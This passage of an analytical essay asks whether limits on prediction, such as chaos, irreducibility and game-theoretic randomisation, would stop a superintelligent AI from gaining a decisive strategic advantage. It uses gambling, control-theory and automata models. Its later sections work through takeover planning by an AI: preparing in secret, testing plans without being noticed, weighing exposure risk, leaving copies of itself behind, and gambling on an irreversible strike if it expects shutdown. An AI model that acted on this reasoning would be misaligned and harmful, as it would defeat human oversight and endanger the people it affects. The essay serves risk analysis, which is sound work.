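The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to Barak and Edelman's use of chaos. In a chaotic system that stays within a limited range of states, such as the weather, knowing the starting state eventually stops improving forecasts, and the best forecast becomes the long-run average. But wealth and technology don't stay within a limited range, at least on the scales that matter here. They have grown for centuries without settling around an average. An advantage gained today might therefore persist and compound instead of fading as it would in a system like the weather.

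Barak replied that one can divide such a process into a trend and a chaotic part. The trend needn't be stationary, but a fairly simple rule predicts it about as well as anything can. The chaotic part amounts to noise over the long run. Complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, so the simple rule provides most of the accuracy over long horizons.

This is a good answer about forecasting, but a strategist can also change the trend. If two firms start at the same size, and one grows at 10% a year and the other at 12%, the second will be about two and a half times as large after 50 years. Its managers only have to make slightly better decisions each year, and they may have no idea at the start what the economy will look like 50 years later.

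That example partly supports Barak and Edelman, because the faster firm wins through short-term skill, which they say humans with AI assistance would also have. But if nobody can plan well over ten years, an AI can use the same simple long-term strategy as everyone else and try to win by carrying it out better. The dispute then shifts from prediction to execution, and Barak and Edelman's argument holds only if the humans' tools are about as good as the AI's own abilities and the humans use them about as well.

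In support of this, they suggest that humans might extract powerful short-term components from a long-term AI, or use AI to build software that is provably secure against hacking. But they also mention a discouraging precedent from chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs could beat programs playing alone. By 2022, there had been no major tournament for such teams since the programs became much stronger, presumably because the human partner had become superfluous. Chess has fixed rules and no need for public trust, so it may be a poor guide to running a country, but it does show that having the same tools isn't enough to keep a human useful.

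Heninger and Johnson accept the premise about chaos but reject the conclusion. They point out that choosing good rules of thumb is difficult, so optimal performance may demand great skill even when detailed prediction is hopeless. They also think many things humans do badly are not inherently unpredictable. In their view, Barak and Edelman's argument suggests that a superintelligence's advantage would be smaller than one might expect, but not that it would be close to zero.

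### Why an AI can't think its way to better predictions

Benthall asks how an AI could improve its predictions by modifying itself. He starts from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear.

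Benthall then argues that the resistance to improving prediction is high. In his model, a predictor starts with some beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and updates them with data according to the rules of probability. It could get better in four ways:

- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but no calculation can be better than exact.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
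- It could start with better beliefs, but without data it has no way to tell which beliefs are better.
- It could get more informative data, for which there is no known limit, but this means interacting with the world.

An AI that only rewrites its own code will therefore reach a limit set by its hardware and data. This argument relies on a lack of information, so it would hold even in a world without chaos or irreducible processes.

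The argument is convincing for an AI that has no access to anything outside itself. However, an AI trying to dominate the world would presumably be connected to it. Sotala adds that much of the necessary feedback already exists in records. Chess players improve by studying published games, guessing each move and then checking what the grandmaster played. An AI could similarly test its model of human behaviour against the enormous quantity of conversation online. Those conversations would teach it little about how people react to something unprecedented, and some fields, such as physics, would probably require new experiments.

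Benthall says the argument isn't decisive, and concludes that concern about AI should turn to policy on who stores and controls data. That advice fits his analysis better than the title *Don't Fear the Reaper* does, because if hardware and data limit prediction, an AI or a company that controlled an unusually large share of both could predict unusually well.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a similar point about data and argues that computation also limits planning. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world has no fixed list of moves. Heylighen argues that an AI trying to eliminate every obstacle to its goal would face the same problem. These obstacles include hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs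 and nesting birds. Removing one can also create another, since replacing wood with metal stops termites but allows rust, and replacing metal with concrete allows concrete rot. He concludes that a takeover by such an AI is "astronomically" unlikely.

The calculation rules out a planner that checks every possibility, but chess programs beat every human while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. They use learned or programmed judgments about which moves deserve attention. Heylighen agrees that intelligent systems need such shortcuts, and says language models have acquired theirs from human writing, along with human values. He argues that an AI without those values would be overwhelmed by irrelevant possibilities. But chess programs pick out the relevant moves using judgments that contain no ethics. A decisive strategic advantage also requires only that its holder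 overcome all opposition, which doesn't include obstacles such as termites.

Heylighen's stronger argument is that many practical problems contain uncertainty that no amount of reasoning removes. Better crime statistics might show where burglaries will be frequent, but nobody has the data to say who will commit one and when. He says extra reasoning ability therefore has diminishing returns in dealing with societies, markets and individuals, though it continues to help in mathematics and programming. Like Barak and Edelman's similar view, this argument doesn't show whether diminishing returns would leave a superintelligence with a small advantage over humans or a large one.

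### Irreducible processes and unmodellable systems

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility suggests another limit on planning. If a strategy depends on the exact outcome of an irreducible process, even a more intelligent planner has no shortcut to it.

In November 2024, Wolfram discussed AI risk with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a four-hour conversation, published as Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*. Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens human existence, mainly because giving an AI the right goals is very hard and it could develop goals nobody intended. Wolfram acknowledged potential risks and returned repeatedly to irreducibility. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), he also said that he was used to dealing with computers smarter than himself and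 that he regards the universe as smarter than he is.

The comparison with nature is only partly reassuring, because storms and other unpredictable natural processes don't plan against people, as a superintelligence could. Irreducibility also applies to the AI. If its computations are irreducible, its overseers can't reliably find out in advance what it will do, which makes Yudkowsky's worry about unintended goals harder to dismiss.

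Irreducibility also concerns exact outcomes. Wolfram has long held that irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility, which are features that one can predict by a shortcut, and that science consists largely of finding them. For example, an engineer can calculate the pressure in a tank of gas even though nobody can follow every molecule. Irreducibility would limit strategy only if it affected the features on which a strategy depends, and Wolfram's general principle doesn't identify those features.

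Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in the 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that a machine with general intelligence is impossible. In their view, it would have to emulate the human mind, which depends on a complex system, the brain and nervous system. Such systems are open to their surroundings, change how they work over time and behave differently in different contexts. Landgrebe and Smith believe no mathematical model can capture them well enough for a computer to reproduce what they do.

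If this argument is right, a superintelligence can't be built, so the question of what it could achieve doesn't arise. The weak step is the inference that a machine can't match human performance unless we can model how people achieve it. Calculators and chess programs outperform people without reproducing their methods. The argument is more plausible if taken only as a claim about predicting people and societies, but it then applies to human strategists too. Generals and politicians have no adequate mathematical model of society either, and some of them have still gained enormous power.

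### What the embedding theorems add

These arguments concern limits that would apply even to a predictor that stood outside the world and never influenced it, and none of them depends on Wolpert's theorems. Heninger and Johnson rely on chaos, and Barak and Edelman rely on both chaos and the difficulty of predicting large numbers of people. Benthall points to a shortage of hardware and data, Heylighen to too many possibilities and too little information, and Landgrebe and Smith to the difficulty of modelling complex systems.

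The theorems come closest to mattering when people respond to being predicted. AI Impacts gives the example of financial markets, where traders who find a pattern and act on it tend to destroy it. This resembles the machine with the lamp, but the resemblance adds little support to the argument, because Wolpert's theorem about mutual prediction rules out only infallible prediction. Markets are hard to predict because competitors are looking for the same patterns. The theorem would hold even if markets were easy to predict, so one has to study markets to learn how hard they are to predict.

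### How far above human level the limits may lie

Even if the limits are real and affect many matters of strategy, it still matters a great deal where they lie. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence wrote that beyond some time "things become too misty to compute any more". Sotala accepts this but sees no reason to think humans are already near the limit. Human intelligence has constraints unrelated to how predictable the world is, such as the width of the birth canal, the energy that brains consume and the speed at which neurons transmit signals, so it would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped just where further intelligence ceased to be useful.

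Sotala also gives some evidence that prediction can be improved. Research on experts suggests that people can usually keep track of only about three causes and six steps when imagining how a situation will develop. One economist used three variables (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly accurately how Poland would fare after abandoning socialism. Less expert forecasters considered two variables and relied mostly on their political views. The economist expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, because the government was more reluctant to close factories than it had promised to be. One more variable would have improved the forecast, and a computer can handle thousands. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, so even among humans, how far ahead someone can predict depends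 partly on the forecaster.

This shows that the limit on prediction need not be at human level, but not that it is far above it. A simulation with thousands of variables helps only if the AI knows how they affect one another, and for some political questions the necessary information may not exist. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask how anyone could have foreseen the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Sotala rules out a single master plan that allows for every possibility. He expects an AI's advantage to come from learning faster than its opponents and reacting better as events unfold.

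Ord (2026) takes very rapid AI progress seriously and reaches a compatible position. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* studies what happens if AI systems design their own successors. Much depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to produce each successor. If the first generation took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Ord thinks this is very unlikely because training a model or building a chip factory takes some minimum time. He expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while, then exponential at a much higher rate than before, and finally to level off.

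AI progress might level off because intelligence itself has limits. "Even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent," Ord writes. It would still have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game from a bad enough starting position, and might face intractable prediction problems in chaotic systems or among other agents. Limits in hardware, algorithms or data might also stop progress well before that point.

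Yet Ord also warns that such an acceleration could widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Suppose some measure of capability, such as how efficiently the AI uses its computers, doubles every year. A three-month lead is then an advantage of about 19%. If it doubles every month, the same lead is an eightfold advantage. As in Bostrom's account, the lead then comes from speed rather than foresight.

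## How far partial prediction can carry a plan

Even the optimal reasoner that Ord describes would often have to act on forecasts only somewhat better than chance. According to the first reply, such forecasts may be enough to carry out a plan. That depends on how accurate they are, how often the planner can use them, and what happens when one is wrong. Simple models from gambling, probability and control engineering describe these conditions fairly precisely.

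### Many small bets

A bettor who correctly picks the winner in 55% of games between evenly matched teams has a 45% chance of losing any single bet at even odds. But the bettor has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 bets of equal size, and a more than 99.9% chance after 1,000. This is because expected profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. In 1,000 bets, the bettor expects 550 wins with a standard deviation of about 16, so 500 wins or fewer would be more than three standard deviations below average.

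A smaller edge also works but takes much longer. To be 99.9% sure of finishing ahead, a bettor who is right 55% of the time needs about 950 bets, and one who is right 51% of the time needs about 24,000.

For the same reason, a planner that deals with many people can succeed even if individuals are unpredictable. If rewording a message raises the response rate from 2% to 2.2%, sending the new version to a million people brings in about 2,000 extra replies, even if the sender can't predict who will reply.

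Bets of equal size leave the winnings idle. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast capital can grow if the bettor reinvests it. Kelly's gambler has a private wire that reports the results of baseball games before they become public, but the wire is noisy and sometimes gives the wrong result. Let q be the probability that a report is right, p the probability that it is wrong, and f the fraction of capital that the gambler stakes each time. At even odds, the long-run growth rate, in doublings per bet, is

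G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f).

This is largest when f = q − p, which gives

G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q.

At 55% accuracy, the gambler should stake 10% of the capital on each bet. The growth rate G is then about 0.0072, so the capital doubles about every 140 bets.

| Accuracy | Best stake, as a share of capital | Bets needed to double the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | about 3,500 |
| 55% | 10% | about 140 |
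| 60% | 20% | about 34 |
| 75% | 50% | about 5 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

Kelly proved that the maximum growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, measured in bits. At fair odds, each bit of information about the results is worth at most one doubling of capital. A wire that is right 55% of the time carries less than a hundredth of a bit per game, yet a gambler who uses it typically has about 150 times the original capital after 1,000 bets.

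The same edge can also ruin a gambler who stakes too much. At 55% accuracy, a gambler who stakes 20% of their capital on each bet makes no progress, and one who stakes 30% typically loses half of it every 43 bets or so. Staking everything each time gives the highest average result, but only because of a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. After 20 bets, the gambler is broke unless they won all 20, which happens about once in 156,000 tries.

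Kelly's result requires that the gambler can reinvest the profits and choose how much to bet. Someone must also keep offering even odds, and Kelly notes that bettors in a pool tend to make the odds fair by exploiting any that aren't. An AI that traded, ran businesses or probed thousands of computers for weaknesses might meet these conditions for a while. It could then accumulate a lot of money or access even if each forecast was poor.

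### Plans in which every step must work

Over many bets, wins can make up for losses, but one failure can ruin a plan if every step has to succeed. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the planner can retry each step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, and the whole plan works about 82% of the time.

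Retries can make up for very poor foresight. A planner with a 55% chance of succeeding on each attempt would almost never complete 20 steps in a row. If it can try each step up to six times, it completes the plan about 85% of the time, using about 36 attempts.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, that the planner notices each failure, and that no failure ends the plan. The benefit of retrying falls quickly if any of this is wrong:

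| Twenty steps, each with a 90% chance | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|
| No retries | 12% |
| One retry per step | 82% |
| Two retries per step | 98% |
| One retry, but the planner misses half of the failures | 32% |
| One retry, but half of the failures end the plan | 32% |
| One retry, but half of the failures come from a mistake that also defeats every retry | 34% |

In the last case, even unlimited retries would raise the figure only to 36%. If a planner fails because it has misunderstood its opponents, rather than because of bad luck, it has to find out what it got wrong before it tries again.

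Dependence between steps can also help. If all 20 steps, each 90% likely to succeed, depended on the same uncertain fact, they would succeed or fail together, and the plan would work 90% of the time without any retries. Multiplying the steps' probabilities therefore underestimates some long plans' chances of success. But if every step rests on the same mistaken assumption, having many steps at which to make corrections doesn't help the planner.

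The 90% is also an illustration, and experiments with AI agents on long tasks are a better guide to how reliable their steps are.

### Steering with feedback

Retrying is a crude kind of feedback. Control engineers study a more continuous kind, in which a controller repeatedly measures a system and adjusts it. Wolpert's theorems rule out an infallible general-purpose controller, but a useful one only has to keep errors tolerably small. Two results from information theory describe how much information a controller needs to do this.

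The first concerns entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has three bits of entropy, because three yes/no questions are enough to find its state. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I.

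Here ΔH(closed) is the reduction in the system's entropy with feedback, ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without feedback, and I is the information the controller gains by measuring the system. Each bit the controller gains therefore reduces the system's uncertainty by at most one extra bit.

Their simplest example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, which a controller can either flip or leave alone. If the controller acts without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards. If it looks first, it gains one bit of information and can always make sure the switch ends up off.

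The controller has to check the switch's position only because neither action leaves the switch in the same position regardless of where it started. If the controller also had a reset button that always turned the switch off, it wouldn't need to know the position. Enough power can therefore substitute for prediction. For example, someone who can lock every exit from a building doesn't have to predict which one people will choose.

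Touchette and Lloyd also apply the bound to a chaotic system whose controller can make only small adjustments, all of which leave the system chaotic. Without measurements, the controller can only disturb the system, and its best option is the adjustment under which uncertainty grows most slowly. To hold the system near a target, it must gain at least as many bits from measurement at each step as this growth adds to the uncertainty. The bound covers one round of measurement and action, as *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) explains, so a controller can gain the same benefit in every round.

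Control theorists have an even more precise result, the data-rate theorem. It gives the minimum rate at which measurements must reach a controller to keep an unstable system steady. Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, extend it from linear systems to a broad class of others. Near the target, uncertainty grows in some directions and shrinks in others. If it grows by factors of a₁, a₂ and so on at each step, the controller needs more than

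log₂ a₁ + log₂ a₂ + …

bits per step.

With R bits, a sensor can divide the range of possible states into 2ᴿ regions and report which one the system is in. If the range triples at each step, the sensor has to distinguish more than three regions on average for the remaining range to shrink. Nair and colleagues prove that any rate above the limit is enough in principle. The controller doesn't need to predict far ahead, because it keeps updating its forecasts with new measurements.

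The theorem assumes that some sequence of actions can bring the system to the target. For a takeover, that assumption is the main point in dispute, so the theorem can't show that a takeover is possible. The proof also ignores limits on computing power, and its formula describes the system only near the target. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that holding a nonlinear system at a point is a fundamentally different problem from stabilising it from any starting state.

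Interruptions also do more harm than one would expect from the average rate of measurement. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) studies a linear system whose controller sometimes receives no data. If errors grow fivefold at each step, a missed measurement multiplies the squared error by 25. To keep the average squared error from growing without limit, the controller must miss fewer than one measurement in 25, even if all the others are perfect. According to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, some noisy channels can also work poorly for arbitrarily long periods, during which a huge backlog of uncertainty builds up.

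An AI might still have a large advantage here. Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to take in information and produce outputs increasingly fast, and to run as many copies that share what they learn. Such a system could stabilize some processes that change too fast for people to follow, but it would need sensors in the right places and a way to act on their readings. Genewein and colleagues also note that the physical world runs in real time, so a faster AI would still have to wait for the results of any experiment it couldn't simulate.

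### Pinball with corrections

Pinball shows how much feedback helps. Heninger calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023) that errors in predicting the ball's path grow about fivefold with each bounce. By the data-rate theorem, a player who could correct the path after every bounce would need only about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) of information per bounce to keep the errors from growing.

To keep the ball within a millimetre of the intended path, the player has to measure its position to within about 0.2 millimetres before each bounce and correct the error. Ten more bounces then require only ten more measurements of the same precision, rather than a single measurement ten million times more precise.

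But the player must be able to act between bounces, and nobody can touch the ball while it is among Heninger's disks. If the player can act only after every third bounce, the error grows 125-fold between corrections, so the measurements have to be precise to eight thousandths of a millimetre. If the player has to wait 12 bounces, the measurements have to be precise to less than the width of an atom. Chaos therefore limits how long the player can go without making a correction, but a player who can make corrections often enough can keep the game going indefinitely.

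Readers of Heninger and Johnson's post debated the same point. One argued that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer, because a tiny push in the right place eventually has a large effect. Another agreed, but only if the controller keeps intervening, since a chaotic system soon departs from the intended course once the corrections stop. The second reader suggested that a planner could leave behind something that continues making the corrections. A human leader does this by appointing loyal subordinates, and an AI might do it by leaving copies of itself.

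Players can also avoid the bounces, as professionals mostly do. According to a commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, skilled players of many games can keep scoring until the counter overflows or they collapse from lack of sleep.

### Planning around unpredictable facts

Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post pointed out that people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by coping with whatever comes. A planner can often cope with events it can't predict in one of three ways.

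A superintelligence can choose a plan that doesn't depend on what it can't predict. Suppose a driver has three hours to reach a meeting. The mountain road takes one hour in dry weather and four in snow, while the motorway takes two hours in either. A perfect forecast might save the driver an hour, but it can't improve the chance of arriving on time, because the motorway already guarantees that. In decision-theoretic terms, the forecast has no value for this goal. How much a planner needs to predict therefore depends on its plan as well as its goal, and a good planner looks for plans that require less prediction.

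A planner also needs less prediction if it keeps its options open. Someone who must commit to a launch date a year in advance has to forecast the weather a year ahead, but someone who can launch on any day in a given month has to forecast only a day or so ahead. Trying several methods has a similar effect. If each of seven independent methods has a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is over 99%, even though the planner can't say which. Most of the effort is wasted, however, and the approach fails if the methods share a weakness.

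Finally, a planner can make the world more predictable. Farmers build greenhouses, companies sign long-term contracts, and pinball players trap the ball with a flipper before they shoot. Like the reset button, these actions lead to much the same result from many different starting points. However, most of them require control over whatever is being made predictable. A government can make traffic predictable by enforcing the rules of the road, but a group that is still trying to take power has to deal with people whose behaviour it can't yet regulate. This method would therefore help an AI keep a decisive strategic advantage more than it would help it gain one.

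### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky uses chess to explain how someone can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines a game between Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player can predict that Kasparov will win, even though they can't predict either side's moves and would make the same guess about the best move whichever of the two was playing.

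His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the friend's turns, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. He needs to know only that the friend wants to get him there, drives competently and knows the city. He doesn't need to know where they start.

Both examples are about an observer, but they also apply to a planner thinking about its own future. The driver doesn't have to plan for every closed road in advance, because a capable driver can find another way on reaching one. Similarly, an AI could begin a plan without knowing most of its later steps if it had good reason to expect that it could work them out along the way.

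The website If Anyone Builds It extends the argument to superintelligence in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. People can easily predict that the chess program Stockfish 17 will beat them, even though they can't predict its moves. The page concludes that as an AI gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve whatever outcome it is pursuing.

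Chess shows that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not, but it can't establish that a superintelligence's victory in a struggle for control is predictable. We expect Kasparov and Stockfish to win because they have played many games and because skill largely decides the result in chess. Nobody could predict that Kasparov would win at fair roulette, however intelligent he was. To predict that a superintelligence would win, we would need to know that skill matters more than chance in such a struggle, and that the AI's starting position and resources were not hopeless.

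### Good approximations

Chess also shows why falling short of perfect performance may not matter in practice. Genewein and colleagues observe that even a superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess, but good approximations are enough to play extremely well.

Genewein and colleagues argue that to show a superintelligence couldn't do something useful, one would have to prove both that the task is hard to do perfectly and that it has no good approximate solution. Theorists know much less about how well tasks can be approximated than about how hard they are to do perfectly. Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find approximations and run them.

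This is a strong objection to any argument that a plan will fail merely because complete prediction is impossible. But it doesn't show that good approximations exist for predicting a war or the reaction to a coup. Genewein and colleagues themselves list incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement among the fundamental limits on prediction and control. They conclude that forecasts of what AI can do should rely mainly on measurement, with theory in a supporting role.

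### A single irreversible attempt

The models so far support the first reply because they let the planner average out or correct its errors. A planner can do neither with an irreversible strike against all opponents. If it is right 55% of the time and gets one attempt, it has a 45% chance of failing, however well it would have done over 1,000 attempts.

Careful preparation can reduce the number of steps that can't be retried, but it can't make up for a poor forecast of the last one. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each allows one retry except the last, which allows none. If every attempt has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan works 74% of the time. If the last step has only a 55% chance, this falls to 45%, and even perfect preparation couldn't raise it above 55%. The last step may itself require several things to go right at once. If it has five independent parts with a 95% chance each,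 it succeeds only 77% of the time.

A low chance of success wouldn't necessarily stop an AI from trying to take control. Kelly acknowledges that if the game ends after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. An AI that expected people to shut it down or replace it soon might have little to lose, and might prefer a 10% chance of success to none.

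Repeated attempts by different AIs can also make up for errors, even if no single AI gets a second chance. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% at the fourteenth attempt. The attempts would probably not be independent, because people would presumably strengthen their defences after the first failure. But stronger defences would help only if people noticed the failure and the defences worked against the next attempt.

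### Secrecy

In Bostrom's takeover sketch, the AI prepares in secret until it is ready to act openly. Secrecy makes feedback riskier to get, because every test or retry gives someone a chance to notice. If each attempt has a 2% chance of exposure, the AI is more likely than not to have been exposed after 35 attempts.

The planner with a 55% chance of success on each attempt needed about 36 attempts to complete its 20 steps. If exposure ends the plan, its chance of finishing falls from 85% to 42%. For a planner with a 90% chance on each attempt and the same limit of six attempts per step, the chance of finishing falls from near certainty to 64%. Better prediction therefore matters more when each attempt is risky, because the weaker planner can no longer almost catch up by trying more often.

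An AI could test some parts of a plan without revealing anything to others. It could try to break into its own copy of a program as many times as it liked, or check its forecasts of public opinion against old polls. It would have much less opportunity to test how armies, governments and the public would respond to an open seizure of power. It could study past coups or run simulations, but these would be informative only if people reacted to an AI roughly as they had reacted to human conspirators.

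## What happens when two predictors compete

An AI would have to predict people's reactions, but those people could also try to predict the AI's moves or make their own harder to predict. According to the second reply, limits on prediction apply to them as much as to the AI, so only the difference in predictive ability matters. Whether the better predictor wins depends partly on how the weaker one can respond.

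### An agent that works out the forecast and defies it

In the lamp puzzle, a wire carries the announcement to the lamp. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes a puzzle with no such wire, in which the predictor keeps the forecast secret. The person being predicted cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option they end up with. They know all the predictor's data and have time to work through it before choosing, so they can arrive at the same forecast and do something else.

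If the data implied that the person would turn left, the person would work this out and turn right, and the forecast would be false. Accurate data therefore can't imply any forecast of this choice. Scriven thinks this puts the predictor in a worse position than someone who only has to keep a prediction secret, because here the prediction is "unmakable."

### Who finishes calculating first

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) points out that Scriven's argument depends on an unstated premise that both sides can finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too slow. If the other person, whom the paper calls the avoider, runs out of time, the avoider never learns the forecast and can't deliberately defy it.

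To forecast the avoider's choice, the predictor must follow the avoider's calculation, which must in turn duplicate the predictor's. Suppose there are no shortcuts, so that following a calculation takes more steps than the calculation itself. If the avoider can do a million steps before choosing and the predictor can do two million, the predictor can follow the avoider's reasoning to the end and forecast the choice, while the avoider gets less than halfway through the predictor's reasoning. If the numbers are reversed, the avoider avoids being predicted, and if they are equal, neither can follow the other's calculation to the end.

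Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an avoider it can't predict. But Scriven needed one avoider that would defeat every predictor, and some predictor could succeed against any given avoider. An avoider couldn't defeat them all by postponing its choice until it had worked out the prediction, because if the predictor also took as long as it needed, neither would ever finish. People responding to an attack also couldn't postpone their choice indefinitely.

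The paradox therefore doesn't apply to a faster predictor that keeps its forecasts secret. Nor does it apply to a predictor with data that the avoider lacks, because Scriven's proof assumes that the avoider knows everything the predictor is using. Wolpert proved that two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other, but his theorem doesn't rule out one inferring the other.

However, acting on a secret forecast can reveal it. Scriven expects the avoider to notice when the predictor keeps anticipating its moves, and then to improve its estimate of what the predictor knows or start choosing at random. He advises a predictor with secret data to hold the data back until using it would bring a very large gain. The sudden strike in Bostrom's takeover sketch fits this advice, because opponents who lost everything in one round could not adapt. However, the AI would be relying on untested forecasts.

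### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

An avoider who can't out-calculate the predictor can still choose by tossing a coin. Game theorists usually study this tactic with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ.

If the other player shows heads with probability q, a matcher who shows heads gains q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average. A matcher who shows tails gains 1 − 2q. When q is 1/2, both are zero, so the matcher breaks even on average whatever it does, even if it knows the other player's whole history and knows that they are tossing a coin.

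John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every two-player game with a finite number of moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each such game has a value, and each player has a strategy that guarantees at least that value on average against any opponent. In many games, including matching pennies, that strategy must be mixed, meaning the player chooses among moves at random with set probabilities. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities, as long as it can't predict or observe the result of the random choice before it moves.

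This helps the less intelligent side, because the guarantee holds against any opponent. But it guarantees only the value of the game, which may be terrible for that side.

### Ten doors

Suppose a building has ten doors and a defender has nine guards, who can each hold one door. The attacker tries a single door. If the defender chooses at random which door to leave unguarded, the attacker gets in 10% of the time, however intelligent it is. If the attacker can predict the choice, it always gets in.

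With only three guards, an attacker with no foresight gets in 70% of the time, even if the defender randomises perfectly. Perfect foresight now adds only 30 percentage points to the attacker's chances, instead of 90. If the defender has ten guards, foresight doesn't help the attacker, because no door is open.

Scriven gives a similar example from nuclear strategy. A defender that concentrates its antimissile missiles around one city has a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. If the attacker chooses at random between two cities, the defender guards the right one half the time, so its chance of success is 37.5%. If the attacker adds three more cities to its list, the defender's chance falls to 15%, even though the attacker has become no better at predicting anything.

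A decisive strategic advantage requires overcoming all opposition, so one building may be too easy a test. Suppose the attacker has to get past five defenders, each with ten doors, and each choosing independently. The table also includes an attacker with partial foresight, who knows which doors are open half the time and otherwise has to guess:

| Guards per defender | One defender, no foresight | One defender, foresight half the time | Five defenders, no foresight | Five defenders, foresight half the time |
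|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 55% | 0.001% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 75% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 70% | 85% | 17% | 44% |

Foresight is far more valuable when the attacker has to defeat every defender. Against five well-guarded defenders, knowing the answer half the time raises the attacker's chances about 5,000-fold, but the attacker still fails 95% of the time. Against five poorly guarded ones, guessing alone succeeds 17% of the time. The model assumes that success against one defender doesn't make the next one easier to defeat, which may understate the attacker's chances, and that defenders don't help each other, which may overstate them.

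Neither side in this game can predict a fair random choice. Which side usually wins depends on the number of guards.

### How much larger a machine has to be

If a defender who has to choose every day draws up one random schedule and repeats it, a cleverer attacker may be able to learn the schedule. Ben-Porath, in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993), studied how much cleverer the attacker must be to profit from this.

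Ben-Porath studied players who each choose a finite automaton, possibly at random, to play a zero-sum game repeatedly. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move determine its next state. Ben-Porath proved that as both machines grow, the average result approaches the value of a single round, even if one machine's size is a polynomial of the other's. A machine with the square or cube of its rival's number of states therefore gains almost nothing when both are large.

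Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives a more general version, in which any lead that grows more slowly than exponentially provides no advantage in the limit.

In the proof, the smaller player tosses a coin n times and builds the results into an n-state machine that repeats them forever. Each state of the larger machine amounts to a plan for guessing the next n tosses. If n is 1,000, a given plan has about a one in seven billion chance of getting at least 60% of them right. Even a machine with a million states has at most about a one in 7,000 chance of containing a plan that does this over a given cycle. To have a good chance, the larger machine would need a number of states that grows exponentially with n.

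In matching pennies, a machine with exponentially more states than its rival can effectively predict it. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that more than 2.001ᵏ states are enough against a rival with k states, if k is large. It also shows that about 1.999ᵏ states do nearly as well, so there is no abrupt change at 2ᵏ. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) considers a stricter goal, which is to win all but a finite number of rounds against every possible n-state machine. This takes about 2ⁿ states, up to a polynomial factor.

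Exploitation can be practical despite these figures, because a small memory has an enormous number of possible states. To beat every 300-state machine, a player would need roughly 2³⁰⁰ states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But 300 bits of memory can be in that many states, and any phone has billions of bits. To exploit someone who keeps repeating the same 300 coin tosses, a computer only has to record them once, keep its place and play them back.

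Ben-Porath's theorem shows that repeating a long random schedule protects a defender against an attacker that can't remember the schedule. It doesn't apply to an attacker with enough memory to store the schedule, so it doesn't show that a much more capable AI would gain little from its extra ability.

### Randomising in practice

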